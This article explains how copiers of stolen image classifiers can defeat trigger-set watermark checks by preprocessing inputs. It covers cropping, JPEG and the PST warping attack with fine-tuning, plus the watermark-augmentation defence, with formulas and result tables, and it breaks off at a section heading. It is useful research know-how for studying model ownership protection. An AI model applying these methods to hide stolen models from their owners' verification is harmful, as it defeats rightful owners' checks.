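# Input preprocessing as a way to evade model watermark verification

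## How owners test a suspect model, and what input preprocessing does to the test

A model watermark is a mark that the maker of a neural network builds into it to recognise copies later. Training a good network takes a lot of data and computing time, but anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy it. A customer can pass on a licensed model, an insider can leak it, and an intruder can steal it from a server. Most research on these watermarks concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list.

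Some schemes write the watermark into the model's weights, so the owner needs the suspect model's weights to check for it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* that a copier is unlikely to hand these over outside a lawsuit. Other schemes put the watermark into the model's behaviour. The owner trains the network to give secret, unusual answers to a few chosen inputs, and later sends those inputs to a suspect service as an ordinary customer would. Watermarks in generated images, such as those that *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) examines, are a separate subject because the detector looks for the signal in a picture the model produced.

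In the behavioural test, the owner queries the suspect model through an interface that the copier runs. The copier's software can crop, rotate, blur or compress each picture before it reaches the network. This input preprocessing changes every input but leaves the model's weights alone. If the secret inputs stop working while ordinary pictures still get the right labels, the owner's test comes out negative even though the model still contains the watermark.

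### Embedding a trigger set and checking it

A trigger sample is a secret input that the owner has trained the model to answer in a chosen way, and the trigger set is the collection of these inputs with their expected answers. In the eleven schemes that Lee and colleagues study, the owner collects source images, turns them into triggers, assigns each a label, and trains the network on them together with the ordinary training data. Large networks have more parameters than their task requires, so they can store these unusual associations as well as the ordinary ones.

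In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned random labels to 100 abstract pictures, which served as triggers, and added two of them to every training batch. They tested the watermarked network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It gave the expected label for all 100 triggers and classified 93.81% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 93.42% for a network without the watermark. On CIFAR-100, the two accuracies were 73.67% and 74.01%. These small differences are consistent with the first of two conditions that *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) sets for a valid scheme: the marked and unmarked models must agree on nearly all ordinary test inputs, and the marked model must give the expected labels for the triggers.

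To test a suspect model $f$, the owner sends each trigger $x_i$ as an ownership query and compares the reply with the expected answer $y_i$. The watermark success rate is the share of the $n$ triggers that match:

$$S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

If $S(f)$ reaches the decision threshold $\tau$, the owner declares the model a copy. Some papers state the same rule in terms of errors. For example, *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) accepts a claim when the share of wrong answers is at most $\epsilon$, so $\tau = 1-\epsilon$.

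A high count of matching labels does not prove ownership by itself, because anyone with access to a network can find inputs that it gets wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a copier who alters pictures of apples almost invisibly until the network labels them aeroplanes, then presents them as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues guard against this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner publishes sealed versions of the triggers and labels before any dispute and cannot change the contents afterwards. A judge then checks that every expected label is wrong for its picture, that the sealed versions match the triggers presented, and that the suspect model returns the expected labels on all but a small fraction of them. The judge has to be trustworthy because the test reveals the triggers, and a copier who learns them can retrain the model to stop returning the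 expected labels.

None of these safeguards protects the channel between the owner and the network. The commitment proves which picture the owner sent, but not that the network received the same one.

### What triggers look like

The simplest triggers are unrelated to the model's task. Examples include Adi's abstract pictures and the irrelevant images in a scheme by Zhang and colleagues, one of three schemes that *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Zhang's scheme for CIFAR-10, using handwritten characters as triggers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Each of Adi's pictures has its own random label, while all of Zhang's images share one label. This difference affects how often an innocent model passes the test.

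Zhang's other two schemes alter ordinary pictures. One pastes something visible onto them, such as a word or a white square, and the other adds a secret mask of random noise. In both, the network can learn the added pattern, not just the training pictures that carried it, so the owner can add the pattern to new pictures for each test. With abstract pictures, the owner sends the same images used in training. *T2S* (2026) observes that watermark triggers can be reused for verification, while an attacker's backdoor usually has to work on inputs the model has never seen.

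Frontier stitching, the method of *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (2017), makes much smaller changes. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. The method moves a training picture $x$ towards a boundary by shifting every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the network's error:

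$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures the error against the true label $y$, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The network misclassifies some of the shifted pictures and correctly classifies others that lie just as close to the boundary. The owner trains the network to give both kinds their true labels. In this family, the expected answer is therefore the correct one, and the owner can recognize a copy because it correctly labels some pictures that other models get wrong.

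*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares its own scheme with several later designs. MEAD joins ordinary pictures from two classes into a composite. BlindMark trains a second network, an encoder, to hide a picture such as a company logo inside an ordinary image where the eye will not notice it. MAB gives random labels to unaltered ordinary images and trains the model to place them far from the decision boundary.

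### What the copier has to achieve

Let $f$ now stand for the stolen network and $g$ for the preprocessing. The copier's service answers a query $x$ with $f(g(x))$. With $A$ for clean accuracy, the copier needs

$$S(f\circ g)<\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(f\circ g)\ \ge\ A(f)-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the loss of accuracy that customers will tolerate. Lukas and colleagues set $\delta$ at five percentage points, and Lee and colleagues likewise leave out attacks that cost more than 5% in accuracy. Both figures are conventions. A photo-tagging service might live with a larger loss, and a medical one with much less.

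The copier can measure $A(f\circ g)$ with the weights and some labelled pictures, but measuring $S(f\circ g)$ requires the secret triggers. The natural strategy is to strengthen $g$ until accuracy begins to drop and hope that the watermark has gone by then. How well the copier can judge whether it has gone depends on what else leaks. The weaker opponent in Lee and colleagues' study knows only that the model carries some watermark. The stronger one knows which scheme the owner used, though not the source images or the trigger set, and can therefore make imitation triggers and test $g$ on them.

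*Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that a practical attack should work without any knowledge of the scheme and require far fewer resources than training a new model. Preprocessing does well on both criteria. In Lukas and colleagues' classification, it requires the stolen weights but no data, and all its computation happens when a query arrives. Removal attacks, which try to erase the watermark by fine-tuning or pruning the model, generally require data and further training, as does model extraction, which trains a new network on the stolen model's answers. However, preprocessing only hides the watermark, so a court that obtained the weights could run the triggers without $g$ and see the expected answers.

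The copier transforms every image sent to the service because they do not know which ones are triggers. Trying to recognise ownership queries and give false answers only to those is a separate attack with its own kinds of error.

### Where the threshold comes from

Guo and colleagues test most CIFAR-10 watermarks with 100 triggers and $\tau = 20\%$. Suppose that an innocent model, one that has never been near the owner's, matches each trigger with probability 10%, as blind guessing among ten classes would, and that the matches are independent. The number of matches $X$ then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The chance of a false accusation is

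$$P(X\ge 20)=\sum_{k=20}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k}\approx 0.0020$$

or about one innocent model in 500. Requiring 21 matches brings it down to about one in 1,200.

To evade detection at the same threshold, a copy that starts with 100 matches must drop to 19 or fewer. Triggers that have lost their watermark answer still match by luck a tenth of the time, so the expected rate falls below 20% only if fewer than one trigger in nine keeps that answer. A stricter owner who required 90 matches would practically never accuse an innocent model, but the copier would then need to make only 11 triggers fail to match. Published success rates after an attack are therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is also reported.

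For some schemes the 10% assumption holds up well. Adi and colleagues' unmarked networks matched 7% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, and Yang and colleagues' clean models matched 9.48% and 1.03%. The match rate depends heavily on the number of classes. On a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, Yang and colleagues' clean model matched 48.8%, so a 20% threshold would wrongly flag nearly every clean model as stolen.

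Other schemes break the assumption. When all triggers share one expected label and resemble one another, an unmarked network may well put most of them into the same class, so it matches either most of them or almost none. The average over many innocent models can still be 10% while one model in ten matches almost everything, which makes the binomial figure useless. Frontier stitching has a different problem because its expected labels are the true ones. Any model that classifies slightly perturbed pictures correctly will match many triggers. Lukas and colleagues note that adversarial training, a common way to make a network robust to such pictures, raises the match rate without any contact with the owner's model. Guo and colleagues therefore use 60% for this family.

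Even a small increase in the chance of a match, from 10% to 15%, raises the probability of reaching 20 matches out of 100 from 0.2% to about 11%. That is a good reason to measure thresholds on real unmarked models, as Lukas and colleagues did for each of their schemes.

### The transformations

Cropping keeps a rectangle of the picture and discards the rest. The service then enlarges the rectangle to the size that the network expects. Rotation and scaling move pixels about. Both are affine transformations, which send the pixel at position $(i,j)$ to

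$$(\tilde i,\ \tilde j)=\big(a_{11}\,i+a_{12}\,j+b_1,\ \ a_{21}\,i+a_{22}\,j+b_2\big)$$

Scaling by a factor $s$ sets $a_{11}=a_{22}=s$ and the other coefficients to zero. Rotation by an angle $\theta$ about the origin sets $a_{11}=a_{22}=\cos\theta$, $a_{12}=-\sin\theta$ and $a_{21}=\sin\theta$, and the shifts $b_1$ and $b_2$ move the centre of rotation to the middle of the picture. New positions seldom fall on the pixel grid, so the software computes each new value from its neighbours (bicubic interpolation uses a 4 by 4 square of them), which smooths fine detail a little even when the movement is slight. Content near the edge can move considerably; for example, turning a CIFAR-10 picture by 10 degrees shifts the centre of an 8 by 8 patch in the corner by about three pixels.

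Gaussian noise changes each pixel's value but not its position. For each pixel, the service draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds it to the pixel's value. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, Lukas and colleagues try values of $\sigma$ from 0.01, which is hard to see, to 0.2, which is obvious.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

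$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v)$$

The weights $K$ add up to one. They are equal in a mean filter, and in a Gaussian filter they decrease with distance in proportion to $\exp(-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2)$. A median filter uses the middle value of the neighbourhood instead of an average, which removes isolated specks and keeps edges fairly sharp.

Colour quantisation reduces the number of permitted values. With $b$ bits, the service divides the range from 0 to 1 into $2^b$ equal intervals and moves each value to the middle of its interval:

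$$x'=\frac{\lfloor 2^b x\rfloor+\tfrac12}{2^b}$$

Three bits leave eight levels per colour channel, and no value moves by more than 1/16. Any part of a watermark that depends on smaller differences may disappear, but a value near the edge of an interval can jump to the next level, which makes the difference larger.

### JPEG compression, step by step

JPEG is the most familiar of these operations, since most photographs on the internet have already gone through it. It shrinks a file by storing fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the encoder first converts the picture from red, green and blue to one channel for brightness and two for colour, because the eye is more sensitive to brightness. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 16 blocks for a CIFAR-10 picture.

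Each block goes through a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites its 64 pixel values $p(i,j)$ as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern:

$$F(u,v)=\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7}p(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}$$

with $\alpha(0)=\sqrt{1/8}$ and $\alpha(u)=1/2$ for the rest. The coefficient $F(0,0)$ records the average level of the block. Larger $u$ and $v$ stand for finer ripples. Up to this point the encoder has lost nothing of substance, since the inverse transform would restore the block.

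The loss comes with quantisation. A table $Q$ holds one number for each of the 64 positions, generally larger for finer ripples, and the encoder divides each coefficient by its table entry and rounds to a whole number. Decoding multiplies back:

$$F_q(u,v)=Q(u,v)\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

The quality factor $q$, the setting from 0 to 100 that image software often offers, rescales a standard table $Q_S$:

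$$Q=\frac{50}{q}\,Q_S\ \ (q\le 50),\qquad Q=\frac{200-2q}{100}\,Q_S\ \ (q>50)$$

At JPEG quality 90, a standard quantization table entry of 60 shrinks to 12. A coefficient of 25 divided by 12 is 2.08, which rounds to 2, so the decoder recovers 24. At quality 50 the entry is 60, so the same coefficient rounds to zero and the pattern it represents disappears from the block. At quality 10 the entry is 300, and even a coefficient of 140 would round to zero. The decoder then runs the inverse transform on each block, reassembles the picture and converts it back to red, green and blue. Lukas and colleagues vary the quality from 5 to 95, which runs from heavy damage to almost none.

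This arithmetic suggests that JPEG will affect some trigger families more than others. An 8 by 8 white square in the top left corner, one of the triggers that Lukas and colleagues use, fills exactly one block. Every pixel in that block has the same value $c$, so $F(0,0)=8c$ and all other coefficients are zero. Quantisation can do little more than shift the shade slightly. A mask of random noise spreads its strength over all 64 coefficients in every block, and rounding sets many of those to zero.

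### Why triggers might fail before ordinary pictures do

Preprocessing helps a copier only if the watermark success rate falls below $\tau$ before clean accuracy has dropped by $\delta$. Guo and colleagues think this will generally happen, because the model has had to memorise answers that contradict what the pictures show. For example, it may have learned to give a photograph of a cat a different label when there is a patch in the corner. That label depends on the patch alone, so once a transformation has damaged the patch, the rest of the picture is evidence for "cat".

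Abstract pictures have no true label, so they need a slightly different explanation. CIFAR-10 supplies 5,000 training photographs for each class, showing different animals and vehicles in different positions, and standard training also mirrors some of them. The network is therefore trained on many variations of a cat. It is also trained on each abstract trigger many times, but always with the same pixels unless the owner arranges otherwise. This training does not require the network to give the same answer when those pixels are moved or blurred.

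This is a hypothesis, and it may not hold everywhere. A network can learn a general form of a patch that appears on many training pictures, perhaps well enough to recognise it when it is crooked or faded. MAB deliberately moves its relabelled pictures away from the decision boundary. Owners can also use watermark augmentation, training on cropped, rotated or blurred versions of the triggers, which removes the asymmetry the argument depends on. Frontier stitching does not fit the argument because its expected labels are true, so a blur that removed only the small perturbation would tend to restore the answer the owner wants. If preprocessing defeats these triggers, it must be because they lie so near a boundary that any disturbance can push them across, or because the threshold for them is high.

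A trigger's location in the picture may also affect whether it survives preprocessing. Yang and colleagues argue that local triggers are fragile because cropping, scaling or compression can destroy the one region that contains them. They spread their own trigger over the whole image by applying JPEG-style quantisation at quality 90. Cropping a CIFAR-10 picture to its central 24 by 24 pixels leaves only a quarter of an 8 by 8 corner patch, and cropping it to the central 16 by 16 leaves none. Cropping also removes part of a whole-image trigger, but every remaining part of the picture still carries the signal.

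Spreading the trigger across the image may only replace one weakness with another, though. An invisible whole-image trigger has to consist of small differences, often in fine detail, and blur, noise and compression alter fine detail across the whole image. A solid patch should survive these operations fairly well and be damaged most by being moved or cut off. If that is right, a copier who does not know which type of trigger the owner chose would do better to combine a geometric transformation with one that alters pixel values than to apply a strong version of only one.

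## Warping every input: the PST attack

Guo and colleagues' PST attack (pattern embedding and spatial-level transformation) combines both kinds of change. It filters some of a picture's pixel values and then warps the whole image. When they published it at IJCAI in 2021, most attacks on trigger sets either fine-tuned the stolen model or tried to detect ownership queries and falsify the answers. Guo and colleagues describe PST as the first attack to work by transforming the inputs.

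Research on backdoors had already exposed the weakness that PST exploits. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, so in this setting the person running the model wants the trigger to fail. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 square in the bottom right corner of some pictures, and then moved the square. It produced the attacker's label every time in its original position, but less than half the time when moved two or three pixels. Dimming the square also made it less effective, while brightening it made no difference.

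Someone who has never seen the trigger cannot move it separately, so Li and colleagues then transformed whole pictures. Mirroring them left to right cut the backdoor's success rate on one network from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Shrinking each picture by four pixels and padding it at random with black lowered the success rate to 1.6% and clean accuracy to 87.6%. Mirroring failed against a different, symmetrical trigger, which still worked 95.7% of the time.

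Their training procedure helps explain these results. They padded the ordinary pictures by four pixels and cropped them at random positions before stamping the square onto any of them. During training, the objects in the pictures therefore shifted by up to four pixels from one pass to the next, while the square stayed in the same place.

### One picture through the three stages

PST enlarges a picture, filters it along a random grid, warps it twice and shrinks it again. Written as a single function, with the first operation on the right, it is

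$$g = R_{1/5}\circ E\circ A\circ M\circ R_{5}$$

where $R_5$ enlarges the picture fivefold, $M$ is the median filter, $A$ an affine transformation, $E$ an elastic one, and $R_{1/5}$ returns the picture to its original size.

Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel photograph of a cat has a 4 by 4 white square in the bottom right corner. Bicubic interpolation enlarges the photograph to 160 by 160 pixels and the square to 20 by 20. Guo and colleagues chose this method because it leaves fewer artefacts than simpler ones, which helps to preserve clean accuracy. Enlarging the image first also allows finer movements later, since each pixel in the enlarged image is a fifth as wide as an original pixel.

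Next, PST selects random rows and columns at intervals of five pixels and applies the median filter to every pixel on them. With 32 rows and 32 columns, the grid covers 9,216 pixels, or 36% of the canvas. The change is hard to see because neighbouring pixels in an enlarged picture are nearly equal. The filter changes nothing inside the white square. It acts mainly on edges and isolated specks, and Guo and colleagues intend it to weaken the unusual pixels that make up some triggers.

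The third stage moves things. PST draws a random affine transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, under the condition that no pixel travels more than $\gamma$ in either direction:

$$|\tilde i-i|\le\gamma,\qquad |\tilde j-j|\le\gamma$$

The bound is 15 pixels on the large canvas, or three pixels in the original image. A rotation about the centre could reach roughly ten degrees before a corner exceeded the bound.

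The elastic transformation then bends the picture unevenly, as if someone had printed it on rubber. It starts from a field $U$ that holds a random number for every pixel, smooths the field with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$ and multiplies the result by $\alpha$:

$$\Delta(i,j)=\alpha\,(G_\sigma * U)(i,j)$$

Each pixel moves by $\Delta$, with separate fields for the horizontal and vertical directions. The smoothing makes neighbouring pixels move together. A larger $\sigma$ gives broader bends and a larger $\alpha$ gives deeper ones, and PST adjusts both so that the displacement again stays under $\gamma$. Since the bound applies to each warp separately, the two warps together can move a pixel by up to six original pixels.

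The final shrinking returns the cat picture to 32 by 32 pixels. The white square may have moved three pixels left and become slanted, or it may have moved so far right that only a strip one pixel wide remains in the frame. The cat has moved too, but usually within the range of positions cats have in ordinary training pictures. PST draws new random numbers for every query, so the same trigger reaches the network in a different form each time.

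### What PST does without fine-tuning

The experiments use ResNet classifiers and trigger sets of 100 pictures. Guo and colleagues test four kinds of trigger: perturbation triggers made by frontier stitching, ordinary pictures with a patch, ordinary pictures with the word "TEXT" across them, and unrelated images. The PST settings are the same for all four, so the copier does not need to know which kind the owner chose.

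For comparison, Guo and colleagues used five defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network err. Bit-depth reduction quantises colours, Shield applies JPEG compression, and feature distillation uses a variant of JPEG adapted to neural networks. Pixel deflection replaces some pixels with nearby ones, and the fifth defence is Gaussian blur. These methods target small perturbations, so the researchers made them stronger until clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 70%.

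Each cell below gives the watermark success rate, then the clean accuracy, in per cent, for CIFAR-10. The decision threshold is 60% for perturbation triggers and 20% for other triggers.

| Preprocessing | Perturbation | Patch | Text | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 92 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 92 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 36 / 45 | 100 / 48 | 89 / 48 | 11 / 47 |
| Shield (JPEG) | 34 / 67 | 100 / 63 | 97 / 61 | 11 / 66 |
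| Pixel deflection | 47 / 51 | 94 / 56 | 80 / 54 | 11 / 53 |
| Feature distillation | 61 / 57 | 100 / 59 | 53 / 59 | 15 / 55 |
| Gaussian blur | 46 / 54 | 98 / 66 | 6 / 62 | 15 / 66 |
| PST without the median grid | 46 / 83 | 11 / 86 | 11 / 84 | 6 / 83 |
| PST | 43 / 82 | 9 / 85 | 11 / 84 | 6 / 82 |

The methods differ most in the patch column. Under bit-depth reduction, the network misclassifies more than half of ordinary pictures but still gives the expected label for every patched one. With JPEG compression, it also gives the expected label for 100% of patched pictures, while clean accuracy falls to 63%. This is consistent with how JPEG works, since it discards fine detail and a flat block of colour has almost none. PST lowers the patch figure to 9% and keeps clean accuracy at 85%.

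Blur reduces text triggers to 6% but barely affects the patches. The strokes of a word on a 32-pixel picture can be only a pixel or two wide, so averaging neighbouring pixels probably washes them out while leaving a solid patch recognisable.

Unrelated-image triggers fail under every method, even though they look nothing like the small perturbations the borrowed defences were meant for. This would be expected if the network has memorised particular pixels and learned nothing more general about the trigger. Perturbation triggers drop below their threshold under every method except feature distillation, which leaves them one point above it.

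The comparison is fairer for some columns than for others. Guo and colleagues deliberately pushed the borrowed defences to a heavy loss of accuracy, so the 66% beside JPEG's success against unrelated images does not show how much accuracy had to be lost. Milder compression might have worked as well. The conclusion is firmer for patches, because none of the five methods works against them even with a loss of accuracy that no copier would accept. The same contrast may partly explain why Lukas and colleagues later found preprocessing to be a weak attack, since the only geometric change in their benchmark is a mirror image.

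Removing the median grid, the "pattern embedding" in PST's name, changes the watermark success rate by at most three points on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the attack's effect there comes from resizing and warping.

PST alone still lowers the copied model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight to ten points. Lukas and colleagues and Lee and colleagues allow a successful attack to lose at most five points, so PST alone would not count as successful against any of the four kinds of trigger, although all four drop below their thresholds.

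On CIFAR-100, PST loses less accuracy but also leaves more of one watermark in place. Clean accuracy falls five or six points, from 73–75% to 68–69%. The share of triggers that still work drops to 20% for perturbations, 7% for text and zero for unrelated images. Patches stay at 20%, twice the 10% threshold that Guo and colleagues set for this dataset, so the owner would still identify the copy. JPEG compression does far worse here, leaving 97% of patch triggers working while clean accuracy falls to 30%.

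On CIFAR-100, adding the median grid raises the patch model's clean accuracy from 61% to 69%. This is hard to explain, because an extra distortion should not make ordinary images easier to classify, and on CIFAR-10 it does not. The filter may remove artefacts that matter more when the network has to distinguish a hundred classes, but the experiments do not show whether this is the cause.

### Adding fine-tuning

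The second part of the full attack changes the model's weights. Before putting the stolen model online, the copier collects 25,000 unlabelled pictures, warps them with PST, and records the labels the model gives them. The copier then trains the model on these pairs for ten epochs, or passes through the data, so that it adapts to the distortion it will encounter in use. *DeepSweep* (2020) combines the same two steps as a defence, transforming both the infected model and its incoming pictures to disarm eight common backdoor attacks.

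The attacker doesn't have to pay for labels, and the computation is modest. Ten passes through 25,000 pictures amount to 250,000 training examples. Guo and colleagues trained the original models for at least 60 epochs, which is at least three million examples for the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on unwarped images and served them without preprocessing. The CIFAR-100 results below again list the watermark success rate before clean accuracy.

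| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Perturbation | Patch | Text | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PST alone | 20 / 69 | 20 / 69 | 7 / 69 | 0 / 68 |
| Fine-tuning alone, CIFAR-100 pictures | 93 / 71 | 100 / 71 | 95 / 70 | 85 / 71 |
| Fine-tuning alone, CIFAR-10 pictures | 73 / 66 | 74 / 67 | 88 / 67 | 75 / 66 |
| PST with fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 pictures | 18 / 73 | 3 / 74 | 5 / 73 | 0 / 73 |
| PST with fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 pictures | 16 / 69 | 5 / 70 | 7 / 69 | 0 / 69 |

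Fine-tuning alone never brings the share of working triggers near the thresholds. Combining it with PST lowers that share from 20% to 3% or 5% for patch triggers, so the copy now evades all four tests. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone leaves between 59% and 100% of the triggers working, while the combination leaves 1% of the patch triggers working, with clean accuracy at 91%.

Recovering accuracy matters to the copier as much as weakening the watermark. On CIFAR-10, the full attack lowers clean accuracy by two or three points when the copier uses pictures from the model's own domain, well inside the five-point limit, and by four or five points with pictures from the other dataset. The smaller drop applies to a copier with many in-domain pictures. Guo and colleagues used 25,000, half the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and produced them by augmenting the dataset itself. They also found that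 accuracy rises with the number of unlabelled pictures.

The PST paper concludes that fine-tuning both restores accuracy and weakens the watermark further. This is true for patch and text triggers, but fine-tuning with CIFAR-100 images raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 perturbation triggers from 43% to 47% and on the unrelated images from 6% to 8%. Both remained below the threshold.

A patch success rate of 1% is lower than the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would give. This is probably because the network now classifies the animal or vehicle under the patch correctly, and the true label is never the one the owner expects. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their backdoored networks. When they mapped which pixels most influenced the answer, the map centred on the square for an untouched trigger and on the outline of the object after they transformed the picture.

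### How much the numbers support

Guo and colleagues ran each random transformation five times. From those runs, they report the average clean accuracy but the lowest watermark success rate, which is the best result for the copier. They say using averages leads to the same conclusion.

A rough calculation shows where the choice could matter. Suppose that each of the 100 triggers matches independently with probability $p$. The success rate then varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, and the lowest of five runs falls on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean:

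$$\text{lowest of five}\approx p-1.16\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

For patches on CIFAR-10, the lowest value of 9% corresponds to an average of about 13%, still well below 20%. For text triggers on CIFAR-100, the lowest value of 7% corresponds to an average between 10% and 11%, just above the 10% threshold, so a typical test of that copy might have fallen on either side of it. The real spread between runs could be smaller, since some triggers probably survive most warps and others survive almost none.

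The randomness also gives the owner an opening. An ordinary service returns the same label whenever it receives the same picture, so an owner can send each trigger five times and count a match if any reply fits, without accusing more services of that kind. If a trigger had a 13% chance of surviving each new warp, about half the triggers would match at least once:

$$1-0.87^5\approx 0.50$$

The copier could defeat repeated queries by computing the random numbers from the picture itself, so that the same picture always gets the same warp. An owner who repeats queries would also have to allow for honest services that randomise their inputs for other reasons, because repetition would raise those services' match rates too.

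A higher threshold is justified for perturbation triggers (60%, against 20% for the others) because, in Lukas and colleagues' account of frontier stitching, the unmarked network already classifies half of the trigger pictures correctly, and so matches half of the expected labels. A copy that scores 43% therefore gives the owner no more evidence than the unmarked network would. The higher threshold still makes the copier's task easier, since only 41 triggers in 100 have to fail, compared with 81 in the patch test.

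On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the 10% threshold is too strict. If an innocent model matches each trigger with probability 1%, the chance of ten or more matches is less than one in ten million. An owner willing to accept the one-in-500 risk implied by the CIFAR-10 threshold could require only six matches. Text triggers would then identify the copy even in the copier's best run, where 7% of them match. These figures again assume that matches are independent, which is doubtful for text triggers because they share a label.

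These results all come from pictures 32 pixels wide. In *Rethinking the Vulnerability of DNN Watermarking*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) reran PST on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, after checking their implementation with Guo and colleagues. On a VGG16 network, the success rate of text triggers fell from 92% to 44%, and clean accuracy fell from 64% to 14%. Three other networks kept between 17% and 24% of clean accuracy, while 52% to 58% of the text triggers still worked. Unrelated images used as triggers worked as rarely as on CIFAR, at 7% or less. On a set of celebrity faces, 77% of the text triggers still worked, while clean accuracy fell from 85% to 40%.

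These reruns served as the baseline for a rival attack, and Guo and colleagues had tuned PST for much smaller pictures, so the collapse may partly reflect unsuitable settings. Larger images alone do not protect a text trigger from geometric change. *Free Fine-tuning* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) found that rotating ImageNet pictures by 20 degrees took the text triggers in a ResNet18 from 82.9% to below 14.3%, although the figure was 91.3% after rescaling. The ImageNet evidence shows that PST's clean accuracy on CIFAR cannot be assumed to carry over to other tasks without further work.

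Guo and colleagues varied $\gamma$, which bounds the strength of the warp, on CIFAR-100. A larger bound made the attack more successful against all four kinds of trigger, but it also lowered clean accuracy for all but the text trigger.

### Training the watermark on warped triggers

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, watermark augmentation. At each training step, the owner transforms the triggers at a random strength and trains the model to give the expected labels for both the transformed and original triggers. Li and colleagues had restored their backdoors in much the same way, by training the network on randomly mirrored and shrunk squares. The square then activated the backdoor 100% of the time under both transformations.

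Each of the three versions of the defence uses one transformation: horizontal shearing (which slants the picture sideways), rotation, or PST itself. In every row below, the copier applies PST to all queries. Each cell gives the watermark success rate and then clean accuracy. The rows without augmentation repeat the earlier results for comparison.

| Owner's training | Perturbation | Patch | Text | Unrelated image |
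|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 43 / 82 | 9 / 85 | 11 / 84 | 6 / 82 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing | 90 / 84 | 84 / 86 | 58 / 84 | 81 / 85 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 85 / 84 | 23 / 84 | 15 / 84 | 73 / 85 |
| CIFAR-10, PST | 100 / 80 | 100 / 79 | 100 / 81 | 99 / 84 |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 20 / 69 | 20 / 69 | 7 / 69 | 0 / 68 |
| CIFAR-100, shearing | 63 / 68 | 70 / 70 | 43 / 68 | 77 / 69 |
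| CIFAR-100, rotation | 64 / 68 | 20 / 68 | 21 / 69 | 62 / 68 |
| CIFAR-100, PST | 99 / 69 | 94 / 68 | 96 / 66 | 100 / 70 |

Training on PST restores the watermark almost completely, to between 94% and 100%. Training on rotation helps perturbation triggers and unrelated images substantially but does little for text triggers and patches. On CIFAR-10, text triggers reach only 15%, too low to pass the owner's test, and patches reach 23%, just enough to pass. On CIFAR-100, rotation doesn't change the result for patches. Shearing works much better than rotation. It isn't clear why, since both are affine transformations and PST can use either, but Guo and colleagues may have used a wider range of strengths for one than for the other.

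The best results in the table assume the owner has guessed the copier's method exactly. In the shearing and rotation rows, which are closer to practice, protection against one warp carries over only partly to another. The owner's triggers also faced PST without its fine-tuning stage, and that stage had made the attack considerably stronger against patches.

If the owner warps only the triggers during augmentation, the network could learn to associate traces of warping with the watermark's label. Li and colleagues guarded against this by transforming the ordinary training pictures too, because they feared that the black border from padding would become a trigger of its own. In a watermarked model, this shortcut would cause false triggering on ordinary pictures when a copier warped every input, which would lower clean accuracy under the attack.

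The table contains some evidence of this. With PST augmentation, clean accuracy under attack falls from 85% to 79% for the patch model on CIFAR-10 and from 84% to 81% for the text model, both of which use a single label for all triggers. It rises from 82% to 84% for the model that uses unrelated images. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, each of those images has its own random label, so a general rule of this kind would not help the network. The pattern is only suggestive, since the perturbation model also loses two points. Counting how many warped ordinary pictures receive the watermark's label would settle the question.

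A copier who expects augmentation can change the attack. Mirroring would be a natural addition to PST, because it reduces accuracy very little and the defence does not train for it. Guo and colleagues did not test such adaptive attacks and left them as an open question. Later designers have tried to prepare for more transformations. Yang and colleagues, for example, simulated several attacks while training ComMark, and 99.99% of its triggers still worked after scaling on CIFAR-10.

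## Seven preprocessing attacks against eleven schemes: the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox

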